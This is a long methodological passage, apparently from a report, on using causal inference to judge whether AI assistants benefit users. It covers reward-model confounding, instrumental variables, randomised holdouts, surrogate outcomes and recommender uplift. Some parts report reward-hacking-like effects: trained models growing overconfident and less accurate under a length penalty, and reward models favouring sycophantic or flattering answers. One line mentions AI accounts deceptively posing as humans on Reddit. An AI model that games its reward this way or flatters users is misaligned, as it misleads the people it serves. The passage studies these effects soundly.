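Among struggling users, 60% have a 70% chance of passing and 40% have a 20% chance, so 50% pass. The same calculation gives 30% for struggling non-users. In the coping group, 90% of users and 80% of non-users pass. The company's logs are therefore identical to the original ones, and weighting again gives a gain of 15 points, all of it due to determination.

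Doubly robust estimation gives the same wrong answer, because the outcome model and the propensity scores both leave out determination. More data would make the company more confident in that answer without correcting it. The error can also go the other way. If the people who turned to the assistant were in the deepest trouble within each group, the assistant's true benefit would be greater than 15 points.

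An unmeasured trait must be strong to produce the whole apparent effect. In the struggling group, determined people are three times as common among users as among non-users, and they pass three and a half times as often as the rest. A weaker trait would account for only part of the gain, so it helps to ask how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to explain all of it, and whether a trait that strong is plausible. Motivation on a voluntary course may well be strong enough.

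### Instrumental variables

The company could distinguish these two explanations without forcing anyone to use the assistant or stopping anyone from using it. Suppose it sends an invitation to a randomly chosen half of its next intake, and that use rises from 50% to 70%. If the assistant does nothing, 64% of people pass whether or not they were invited. If it adds 15 points for those whom the invitation persuades, the pass rate among invited people rises to 67%. Dividing the change in outcomes by the change in use recovers the effect:

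effect of use = (67% − 64%) / (70% − 50%) = 15 points

The invitation is an instrument, something that changes whether people get the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The division makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference in pass rates will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, which the division turns into an error of about 11 points in the estimated effect.

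*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a trial in which workers at large firms had a 50% chance of getting a licence for Microsoft's AI assistant. On average, 38% of those with a licence used it in a given week. Comparing these users with everyone else would bring confounding back, because keen or overloaded workers may be more likely to use the assistant. Comparing all licence holders with all non-holders gives a fair estimate of the effect of having a licence. If a licence saved an average of 19 minutes a week, that would imply a saving of about 50 minutes for each person who used the assistant.

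That last step assumes that a licence helps only through use of the assistant. *Labour by Design* (2022) explains how this assumption can fail even when the instrument is assigned at random. Economists have used a draft lottery to estimate how military service affects later earnings, but some men might have left the country to avoid the draft, which could have changed their earnings even though they never served. In the course example, an invitation that included study tips would cause a similar problem. The method also assumes that the invitation discourages nobody. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) shows that a few such people add little bias if many more respond as intended.

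Analysts sometimes look for instruments in logs. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) uses whether programmers had previously worked with early adopters of GitHub Copilot. Those who had were clearly more likely to adopt it themselves. Whether such contacts affect a project only through Copilot is less certain, because programmers with early-adopting colleagues may also be more skilled, and the study presents this analysis as supplementary. Research on recommendations has used sudden surges in traffic to Amazon products in a similar way.

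Even with a valid instrument, we can estimate the effect only on compliers, the people whose behaviour the instrument changes. According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), learning about people who would always or never take the treatment requires further assumptions. Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, consider the effect on compliers a poor basis for most medical decisions, because nobody knows exactly who the compliers are. In the course, most struggling people already use the assistant, so an invitation would probably bring in mainly people who are coping. The company might measure an effect closer to 10 points than 15, and learn little about the people who rely on the assistant most.

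## Causal methods applied to reward models

A reward model's score can be a misleading measure of benefit because it measures approval, lacks a baseline, or is based on confounded data. Researchers who apply causal methods to reward models work almost entirely on confounding. Their corrections can give developers a better estimate of what people approve of, but rarely address whether the answers help.

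### Users who differ along with their questions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a hypothetical reward model that learns from medical experts to score jargon highly. They ask what a developer has to assume before applying such a model to new users. The main assumptions, as with logs, are no unmeasured confounding and overlap, which here means that each kind of user sometimes asks each kind of question.

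Suppose that 90% of experts prefer the answer with more jargon, but only 20% of patients do. Let ρ be the share of technical questions that come from experts. A plain reward model gets only the question and the answer as input, so it learns the average preference of whoever asked:

| ρ | Predicted preference for jargon on technical questions | True figure for patients | Patients per 1,000 technical comparisons |
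|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 20% | 500 |
| 0.7 | 69% | 20% | 300 |
| 0.9 | 83% | 20% | 100 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 20% | 0 |

When ρ is 0.5, the model's predictions are wrong for both groups but correct on average for a population that is half experts. As ρ rises, the model increasingly misattributes the effect of the experts' taste to the questions being technical.

The developer could give the model the asker's group as an input and let it learn a separate score for each group. This works while there is overlap, although at 0.9 the patients' score for technical questions is based on only a tenth of the technical comparisons. At 1.0 the model has to extrapolate from how patients judged answers to everyday questions. The developer could also penalise the model during training if its internal representation of a question can be used to predict who asked it. This encourages the model to apply what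 it learned from patients' everyday questions to technical ones, which helps only if patients' preferences are much the same for both.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how strongly users' objectives were linked to the type of prompt in an experiment, with ρ from 0.5 to 1.0. They showed how plain reward models can fail and how causally motivated designs can make them more robust. Better predictions of what a patient will choose are useful, but these designs don't use any data on whether the patient improved.

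### Clicks, copies and upvotes

Paid raters are expensive, so developers would like to use the feedback that users leave anyway. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) corrects this feedback for users' mistakes and for their tendency to react mostly to answers they feel strongly about.

Mistakes are fairly easy to correct if the developer knows how common they are. Suppose 60% of users like an answer, but a fifth of those who like it press the wrong button, as do a tenth of those who dislike it. Then 52% of the votes are upvotes, and the developer can work backwards:

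true share = (52% − 10%) / (100% − 10% − 20%) = 60%

CausalRM corrects the training penalty for feedback errors so that it matches the penalty error-free feedback would give. The result depends on the assumed error rates. If nobody who disliked the answer had upvoted it by mistake, the same 52% upvote rate would mean that 65% of users liked it.

For the second problem, CausalRM weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback at all. If users rate 10% of answers about code and 1% of answers about relationships, the weights are 10 and 100, which stops code from dominating the training data.

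Weighting helps less when people who got the same answer differ in how readily they rate it. Suppose half of them like the answer, and 3% of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 1% of the rest. Three quarters of the ratings are then positive. If the weights depend only on the question and the answer, these ratings all get the same weight and the estimate stays at 75%.

On two safety benchmarks for language models trained with the corrected rewards, CausalRM achieved gains of 49.2% (WildGuardMix) and 32.7% (HarmBench).

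Copies are harder to interpret than votes because users have no equivalent way to show that they dislike an answer. To address this, several of the same researchers (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assume in a related paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are the sort of user who would copy an answer they liked in that sort of conversation. A user may therefore like an answer without copying it.

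ImplicitRM estimates the probability that a user liked an answer even though they did not copy it or otherwise act on it. Suppose it currently gives a 60% chance that a user likes an answer. If half of satisfied users copy answers to factual questions, the absence of a copy lowers that chance to 43%. In casual conversation, where perhaps 5% of satisfied users copy anything, it lowers the chance only to 59%. Training alternates between updating these probabilities and refitting two models. One predicts whether a user likes an answer, and the other predicts whether a user who likes it would act on it.

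The logs show only the combined effect of how many users like an answer and how many of those copy it. If 30% of users copy an answer, 60% may like it and half of those copy it, or 30% may like it and all of them copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but no one can confirm that from the copies alone.

The ImplicitRM paper tested its method on three datasets of rated answers by hiding most of the ratings and simulating which satisfied users would act. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method's predictions explained.

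| Dataset | Counting every uncopied answer as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Removing either part of the correction lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF. It fell to 0.68 when the method did not account for satisfied users who don't copy, and to 0.65 when it did not estimate how the tendency to copy varies between answers. A small language model trained on ImplicitRM's scores did better on HarmBench, at 0.93 compared with 0.84 for the simplest method.

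These are large improvements, but real users may give feedback less often than the simulated ones did. Even in the hardest setting, 10% of satisfied simulated users gave feedback, whereas only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. And a perfect correction would still recover only whether the users who gave no feedback liked the answer.

### Combining a small experiment with large logs

Random assignment removes much of this guesswork, but experiments tend to be small and logs large. Lin and colleagues use both. They start with data in which chance decided who read which text, and each reader gave a numerical response, Y. They want to know the average response to a language model that would write different texts, so they weight each text x by how much more often the model would write it:

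value of the model = average of Y × P_model(x) / P_experiment(x)

A text that the model would write twice as often as it appeared in the experiment counts twice in the estimate. Training adjusts the language model to increase this estimate. A doubly robust version also uses predicted responses, which can come from a predictor trained on confounded logs. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, because the designers of an experiment know the probability of each text.

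To test this, Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on reversed responses, which made the best texts look like the worst. A method that relied on the predictor alone did significantly worse, while the doubly robust one did not. However, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because they estimated the experiment's probabilities, which worked better in practice than using the known ones. The results also depend on GPT-4's judgments of which texts were better. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but neither was much better than chance.

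One of their datasets is unusual because Y is the reader's political opinion, not their approval of the text. Readers saw short texts about the 2019–20 protests in Hong Kong and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support Hong Kong. A language model trained on these data learns to write texts that change readers' opinions, whether or not readers like the texts. A changed opinion, like approval, isn't a benefit to the reader, but the same formula works for any recorded outcome.

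### Which features a reward model rewards

Other researchers study how features of an answer, such as its length, affect the score a reward model gives it. If good answers also tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length itself. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't show whether it has, because the long ones may be better in other ways.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a feature of the answer as the treatment and the reward model's score as the outcome. They ask GPT-4o to rewrite each answer so that only that feature changes. Because GPT-4o tends to tidy up other things too, they have it rewrite the rewrite to restore the feature, then compare the scores of the two rewrites.

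In one test, the feature was whether a film review started with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to reviews that did start with a vowel. For one review, the scores were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. The second comparison works if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions, and if the reward for those changes simply adds to the reward for the feature.

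When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect on the score than the simple comparison suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how people had measured it. They also looked at a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases from an earlier one. The newer model had improved less on length than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity. RATE only measures effects on the score, and they note that it isn't clear how these effects carry over to a language model trained on that score.

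Developers can also use rewrites as training data. Adding pairs with the same content at different lengths teaches a reward model to separate content from length. Some researchers also add pairs in which the rewrite damages something that matters, to make the model more sensitive to quality as well as less sensitive to style. *RRM* (Liu et al., 2025) augments the data to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from a general liking for features such as length and format. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with it had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

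A developer can also change the training objective. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* adds a penalty on the mutual information between the score and features such as length, sycophancy and format. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the penalty is lowest when the score reveals nothing about these features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the model's internal representation of an answer into factors, so that the score can depend on some of them and not on shortcuts such as length and agreement with the user. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward to what the prompt asked for instead of penalising particular features.

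Most of these methods require someone to decide which features shouldn't count. This is hard for a feature like length, because a list of six documents is longer than a list of three, but a tenant may need all six. Calling length a bias means claiming that longer answers don't help people more, which comparisons between answers can't establish. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses people's explanations of their choices to train the reward model to focus on the features they mention. This should help separate what raters cared about from what merely came with it, although it still explains only their approval.

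### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising length can make answers worse, even if length is a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). They compared no penalty with two penalty strengths and repeated each run four times.

| | No penalty | With the penalty |
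|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

With a length penalty, the model's answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

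A likely reason is that caveats make answers longer, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Suppose a reward model gives 10 points to a long, careful answer, 7 to a short, careful one and 8 to a short, confident guess. If a length penalty then takes 4 points off the long answer, the guess has the highest score.

Benchmarks can miss this because they score a fixed set of answers. If the set contains only the two careful answers, the penalty seems to have worked, since the short one now beats the long one. A language model trained on the score can still write the guess. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. This holds even if the developer knows every answer's true value. In their proof, the benchmark results are identical in every case and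 only the starting language model differs.

They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts in one benchmark, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five corrected models gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Using one corrected model to pick the best of several answers to maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

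A length penalty may shift the bias towards sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined over 14,000 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could favour them. In the team's own training run, however, the penalty did not measurably favour sycophancy.

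To detect a shift, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model, or at least to select among many of its answers, and then examining the resulting answers. They recommend doing this with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift. Even the full set of checks would rule out a shift only in the features measured.

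A developer can easily check trivia answers against an answer key, but needs some other way to find out whether advice about a landlord has improved.

### Data that would measure benefit

In the deposit example, the developer would have to ask tenants whether they got their money back. Suppose it gives answer A (threaten a lawsuit) to 1,000 randomly chosen tenants and answer B (send these documents) to another 1,000. At the example's success rates, about 400 tenants given A and 600 given B would recover their deposits. The estimated gap of 20 percentage points would typically be off by about 2 points. Lin and colleagues' formula could use these results as Y without modification. The developer would need a third group, given no answer, only if it also wanted to know whether the assistant helps at all.

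The developer could also try the double rewrite on tenants instead of on a reward model. This would mean producing a confident and a cautious version of answer B, assigning them to tenants at random, and recording both approval and deposits recovered. If the confident version gets 10 points more approval but tenants recover no more deposits, the developer has good grounds for treating confidence as a bias. If it also leads more tenants to send the documents and recover their deposits, confidence is part of what makes the answer useful, and removing it would do harm.

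Missing responses would remain a problem, since tenants who won may be more willing to report back. If 60% of the people given answer B succeed, and half of the winners but only a quarter of the losers reply, 75% of the replies will report success. Weighting by recorded traits, as CausalRM does for ratings, would correct this only if those traits explain who replies. Phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply would probably help more.

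Ratings could still be useful, because a developer will have far more of them than reports about deposits. The doubly robust method could start from a prediction based on ratings and use the reports to correct it. If the ratings suggested success rates of 85% for A and 70% for B, the correction would lower A's rate by 45 points and B's by 10. Adding the ratings makes the estimate more precise only if, among people who got the same answer, those who approved of it were also more likely to get their money back.

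## Randomised holdouts and long-run outcomes

Asking tenants whether they got their deposits back can show the effect of one answer. But many possible effects of an assistant, such as lost skills or better habits, build up over months of conversations. To measure these, a developer can run a randomised holdout, which means withholding a feature from randomly chosen people for months and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's.

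### Building a holdout

Memory lets an assistant draw on earlier conversations, so a developer measuring its effect on people should randomise by person. If the developer randomised by session, someone might have memory on Monday but not on Tuesday, and Monday's advice could still affect Tuesday's outcome. Randomising by session suits effects that end with the session, such as how long it takes to find a recipe.

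Each user also has to stay in the same group. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Facebook has done this since 2013 for a holdout that sees no ads in the newsfeed. A formula scrambles each new user's ID, and the result puts 0.5% of users in the holdout for as long as they stay on Facebook. New users keep joining both groups, so the holdout doesn't shrink as people leave.

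The developer should then compare everyone who could use memory, whether or not they did, with everyone who couldn't, because the people who choose to use it may already be more organised than the rest. The trial of licences for Microsoft's AI assistant made the same kind of comparison.

People who leave still belong in the analysis, since some may have left because the feature harmed them. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), 88% of people who had discussed a misconception with an AI were still taking part after two months, compared with 80% of those who had a neutral conversation. If the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, the groups were no longer comparable. The gap between the groups also narrowed over the two months, mostly because the neutral group changed. A developer that stopped measuring its holdout early could mistake such a change for a fading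 effect.

*Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, a guide from Statsig, which sells testing software, suggests withholding a single feature from 1% of users for several months. It also describes holdouts that measure the combined effect of many features. If ten features each raised revenue by 2%, together they should raise it by about 22%, but some of their effects may overlap, and only a group without any of the features would show the true total.

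### Why an ordinary A/B test isn't enough

Most A/B tests compare two versions of a product. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports such a test of a deployed assistant, with about 6,700 users in each group. Over three weeks, users of the new version expressed appreciation more often, and the share still using it after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that users liked the new version better. But both groups had an assistant, so the test can't show whether either was better off than people without one.

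These users averaged more than eight sessions each. Sessions with the same user tend to be alike, so treating each session as a separate person would have made the errors look almost three times smaller than they were.

Even a holdout only compares a feature with whatever the holdout group gets instead. In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026), an AI agent chose the messages for 90% of about 8.8 million inactive users of an app. The other 10% got the company's usual messages, so the trial could show whether the agent did better than the old system, but not whether its messages were better than none.

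### How many people it takes

Effects on people's lives are probably small on average, because so much else affects how a year goes. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. With two equal groups, it needs:

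people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the holdout is a share h of all users, the total becomes:

total = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.05² × h × (1 − h))

With h at 5%, the developer needs about 66,000 users, of whom 3,300 go without the feature. That is about half as many held-out users as in the equal design, because the group with the feature is so large that its average is almost exact. Enlarging that group further would barely shrink the holdout, which can't go below about 3,100.

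Even with many users, the developer of an assistant needs a way to find out how they are doing. If 3% of people answer a survey, the developer would have to invite 110,000 held-out users to get 3,300 responses. The answers could also mislead if the feature affects who responds. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed Facebook users, the response rates in the two groups were 3.1% and 2.4%.

Learning who benefits takes far more people. These figures are for equal groups with the same power and risk of a false alarm:

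| What the developer wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |
| A gap of 0.05 between the effects on two halves of the users | 25,000 |
| A gap of 0.025 between the effects on two halves | 100,000 |
| An effect of 0.05 in each of 20 separate groups | 126,000 |

The second row is four times the first because each estimate uses only half the people, and the errors in the two estimates add up. Halving the gap quadruples the number again.

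Data from other users, however many there are, can't show how memory affects one particular person without assumptions about how alike people are. The developer could switch memory on and off for that person in alternate weeks. But if the person's outcomes vary as much from week to week as outcomes vary between people, detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 240 years, or 60 if they vary half as much. The calculation also assumes that each week is unaffected by earlier ones, but memory is designed to carry information from one week to the next.

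### When nobody can withhold the product

University researchers can ask a random group of people to stop using ChatGPT, or encourage others to start, and then compare the groups as they would in a holdout, even though they can't remove anyone's access. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control group, one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness. Having the control group abstain for a day was sensible, because agreeing to take part might itself make people think about how they spend their time.

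Some people who are asked to stop using a product will not do so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed users about how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a month, then sent real offers to 381 people who had said they would give it up for money. Only 170 accepted, and 113 of those completed the month.

Weak encouragement requires a much larger sample. In the earlier example of the online course, an invitation raised use of the assistant by 20 percentage points. If using it has an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the average difference between invited and uninvited people is only 0.01. Detecting that difference takes about 157,000 people per group, compared with 6,300 for a difference of 0.05. The result would also apply only to people whose behaviour the invitation changed. A holdout is therefore usually the better choice for a developer that can withhold its own feature.

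### When the holdout isn't isolated

A treatment can still affect a holdout group through the people who receive it. When Twitter introduced personalised timelines in 2016, it kept 1% of its users on a timeline in date order. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* that these users still saw posts that people with personalised timelines had chosen to share. The researchers expect this interference to have made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of personalisation.

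Features that people use privately are less exposed to interference between users. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) treats interference as minor in two long experiments on WeChat's search box, because people's use of it depends mainly on their own experience. Asking an assistant for help is often similarly private, but students share answers and colleagues share documents.

A developer can reduce this problem by randomising whole classes or workplaces, but the trial then needs more participants. If classes have 30 students and a tenth of the variation in results is between classes, it needs nearly four times as many students as a trial that randomises students individually.

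People in the holdout can also turn to a rival's assistant. If 40% of them get the same benefit from it, a true effect of 0.05 is measured as 0.03, and the required sample almost triples. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for patients, found an effect that lasted for months, even though patients lost access to the chatbot after their visit. The study suggests that some of them may have gone on to consult other AI tools, which would help explain why the effect lasted.

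As with any baseline, whether switching is an error depends on the decision being made. Switching is relevant to a company deciding whether to keep offering memory, but it makes it harder for a government to learn how assistants in general affect people.

Interference can also make a product look better than it is. In the earlier example, the advice centre closes, so held-out tenants can't use it either. The holdout would show a gain of 14 points, although introducing the assistant raised success by only 10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a similar point about ads. Their holdout measures what happens when one user stops seeing ads, but removing ads for every user might also change prices and the content on Facebook.

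### Surrogate outcomes

Few companies can wait a year before each decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. The largest platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies therefore rely on surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for later ones.

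Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. They use an experiment that recorded the early measures but not the final outcome, and older records that contain both but don't show who got the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model m(s, x) that predicts the final outcome from the early measures s and people's traits x.
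2. Use the model to predict the final outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people.

The treatment must be as good as randomly assigned in the experiment. Its whole effect must also pass through the early measures, so that once we know them, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Finally, the link between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in both datasets. We can't use the two datasets to check whether these assumptions hold, because neither records the treatment and the final outcome for the same people.

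Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California by hiding the long-run results for one of its four sites. Using records from the other three, they found that 18 months of data gave estimates close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual long-run results, because the method leaves out variation unrelated to the early measures.

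The method can fail badly when the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. Suppose a developer uses homework marks as a surrogate for exam results, and in past records each extra point on homework goes with 0.8 points in the exam. In the earlier example, the student who got full solutions scored 90% on homework with the assistant, compared with 60% if she had never used it, so the predicted exam gain is 24 points. But in the exam, without the assistant, she gets 35% instead of 60%, a loss of 25 points, because the solutions deprived her of practice.

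Unmeasured traits can cause the same reversal even if the whole effect passes through the early measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how a change can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, a case of the "surrogate paradox". Suppose keen users click more and stay longer. Clicks then correlate with retention in past records, even if extra clicks on poor content drive people away.

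Reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product tests. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But these comparisons mostly use early activity to predict later activity, so they don't show that activity predicts how people are doing.

The workshop's exceptions also raise concerns about assistants, because they include changes to content quality. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. An update that makes an assistant more flattering seems closer to this kind of change than to a new button.

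### Approval as a surrogate

Preference optimisation effectively treats approval as a surrogate for benefit. The deposit example shows why it isn't enough for people who approve of an answer to do better than people who don't. The first two columns were given earlier, and the last two are new assumptions that fit them:

| | Approve | Get the deposit back | Success among those who approve | Success among the rest |
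|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (threaten a lawsuit) | 85% | 40% | 43% | 23% |
| Answer B (send these documents) | 70% | 60% | 66% | 46% |

Answer A raises approval by 15 points compared with answer B but lowers success by 20 points. With either answer, people who approve are 20 points more likely to succeed than people who don't, so a developer with records only for B might expect A's extra approval to raise success by 3 points. Approval fails Athey and colleagues' test for a surrogate because, among people who approve, success still depends on which answer they got.

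A developer could check approval in this way wherever it has randomised answers and recorded what happened next. It should also check across many past updates whether those that raised approval most also raised benefit. This comparison can mislead, because a group that happens to contain more contented people may give more thumbs-up and also fare better, even if the update did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest splitting each experiment at random and estimating the effect on approval from one half and the effect on benefit from the other.

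Passing the test once wouldn't be enough. One workshop participant warned that a company might find that people who return after a week tend to stay, then send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would return after a week, but returning would no longer predict staying as well as it did before. Training a model to win approval puts the same kind of pressure on ratings, but to a much greater degree. The developer would therefore need to repeat the test on models trained harder for approval, using at least a few long holdouts.

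### Holdouts in practice

Large platforms have kept some holdouts going for years:

| Company | What the holdout went without | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Ads in the newsfeed | 2013 to at least 2022 |
| Twitter | The personalised timeline | 2016 to at least 2020 |
| Facebook | Some quality rules in the ranking | At least two years |
| Facebook | Most notifications | One year |

The notifications experiment shows that long-run effects can differ from short-run ones. Meta's *Notifications* (2023) reports that people who got fewer notifications used Facebook less at first but were using it more after a year. The ads experiment shows that usage can be a poor measure of value. According to Collis's slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, yet both groups wanted about the same amount of money to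 give it up for a month.

Holdouts can also be a waste of effort. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, says that companies eventually end most of them without learning anything. It recommends one mainly when people may respond to a feature differently over time. Memory suits this well, since an assistant learns more about someone the longer they use it. But the feature may change during the test. Twitter kept improving its ranking, partly by using differences between the two groups, so its holdout didn't measure the effect of any single version. Assistants get new models every few months, so a year-long memory holdout would cover several.

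No AI developer appears to have described a months-long holdout for an assistant, its memory or its personality. Searches of the web, news and research papers found only shorter or different tests, although developers may well run holdouts that they don't publish. The closest case is a test of the memory system that GitHub (2026) built for its coding assistant, Copilot. Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports an A/B test in which programmers accepted 90% of the assistant's proposed code changes with memory and 83% without it. The test measured whether programmers accepted the code, not how well the code worked months later.

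OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says that users can turn memory off, but those who do may differ from those who leave it on. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomised trial of ChatGPT access with more than 1,000 students, but the trial covered only one university assignment.

A lack of tools is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI has bought Statsig, whose guide recommends holdouts. The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that AI companies probably use A/B tests mainly to track whether users stay, because it is harder to measure whether an assistant helps people achieve their goals.

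### Is it fair to withhold a feature?

The 3,300 people in the holdout go without the memory feature for a year, which is a loss if it helps people and a benefit if it harms them. When a developer doesn't know which is true, withholding the feature from a few people seems easier to defend than giving it to everyone and never finding out.

That defence fails once the developer has good reason to think a feature protects people. It would be wrong to withhold a better response from users in crisis just to measure how much it helps. Facebook's test of its quality rules, in which it deliberately showed people more clickbait, is harder to justify than its test without ads. A developer should also stop a holdout early if one group is clearly doing worse.

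Consent matters too, and an ethics committee's approval may not satisfy people who were never asked. *Personality and Persuasion* describes the controversy over an experiment in which AI accounts posed as humans on a Reddit debate board to change people's minds. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but the researchers had not told the participants about it. Withholding memory involves no such deception, but the developer would still be studying people's skills or friendships, which they may not expect from a product test.

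A developer could invite users to join a study in which they might have to wait a year for a new feature, and then choose at random which volunteers wait. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone. But they could agree in advance to report how they are doing, which would give the developer data on outcomes that its usage logs don't contain.

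## Recommender systems: clicks caused and value delivered

A recommender system chooses items for each user, such as products in a shop or posts in a feed, usually by predicting what the user will click on, buy or watch. A company that judges its recommender by clicks can overrate it in two ways. Users might have found the same items anyway, in which case the recommender didn't cause the clicks. The recommender may also cause clicks that leave users no better off. Uplift modelling, which estimates how many clicks the recommender causes, corrects only the first error.

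### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Suppose someone visits Amazon to buy winter gloves, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Studies that simply count such clicks have credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of websites' activity and revenue. But a person who needs gloves may well need a hat too, and might have searched for one without the recommendation.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated how often this happens. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records cover 23 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products. Amazon's web addresses show whether a visitor came from a search, a recommendation or somewhere else. About 30% of visits came from recommendations.

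The researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped. On the day of the jump, visits had to be at least five times each of the product's median, the previous day's figure and the average for the week before. They found 4,774 such surges on 4,126 products. Some were unsuitable for this purpose. For example, when George Saunders promoted *Tenth of December* on a television show, viewers may also have become curious about his other books, which Amazon recommended on the same page. The researchers therefore kept only the surges, about 90% of the total, during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady.

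A surge of this kind works as an instrument because it shows the recommendations to more people without making the recommended products more popular. Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a week and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and a surge adds 500 visits and 15 clicks. The new visitors came for the product, and 3% of them clicked on something they apparently weren't looking for. If recommendations affect ordinary visitors in the same way, they cause 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9 would have happened anyway.

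These figures are invented, but the proportions match the study's. Extra visitors clicked about 3% of the time, which accounts for about a quarter of the usual clicks. So at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. The true share may be higher, because the calculation assumes that no ordinary visitor already had the recommended product in mind. And if Amazon removed all its recommendations, people would probably get used to searching more.

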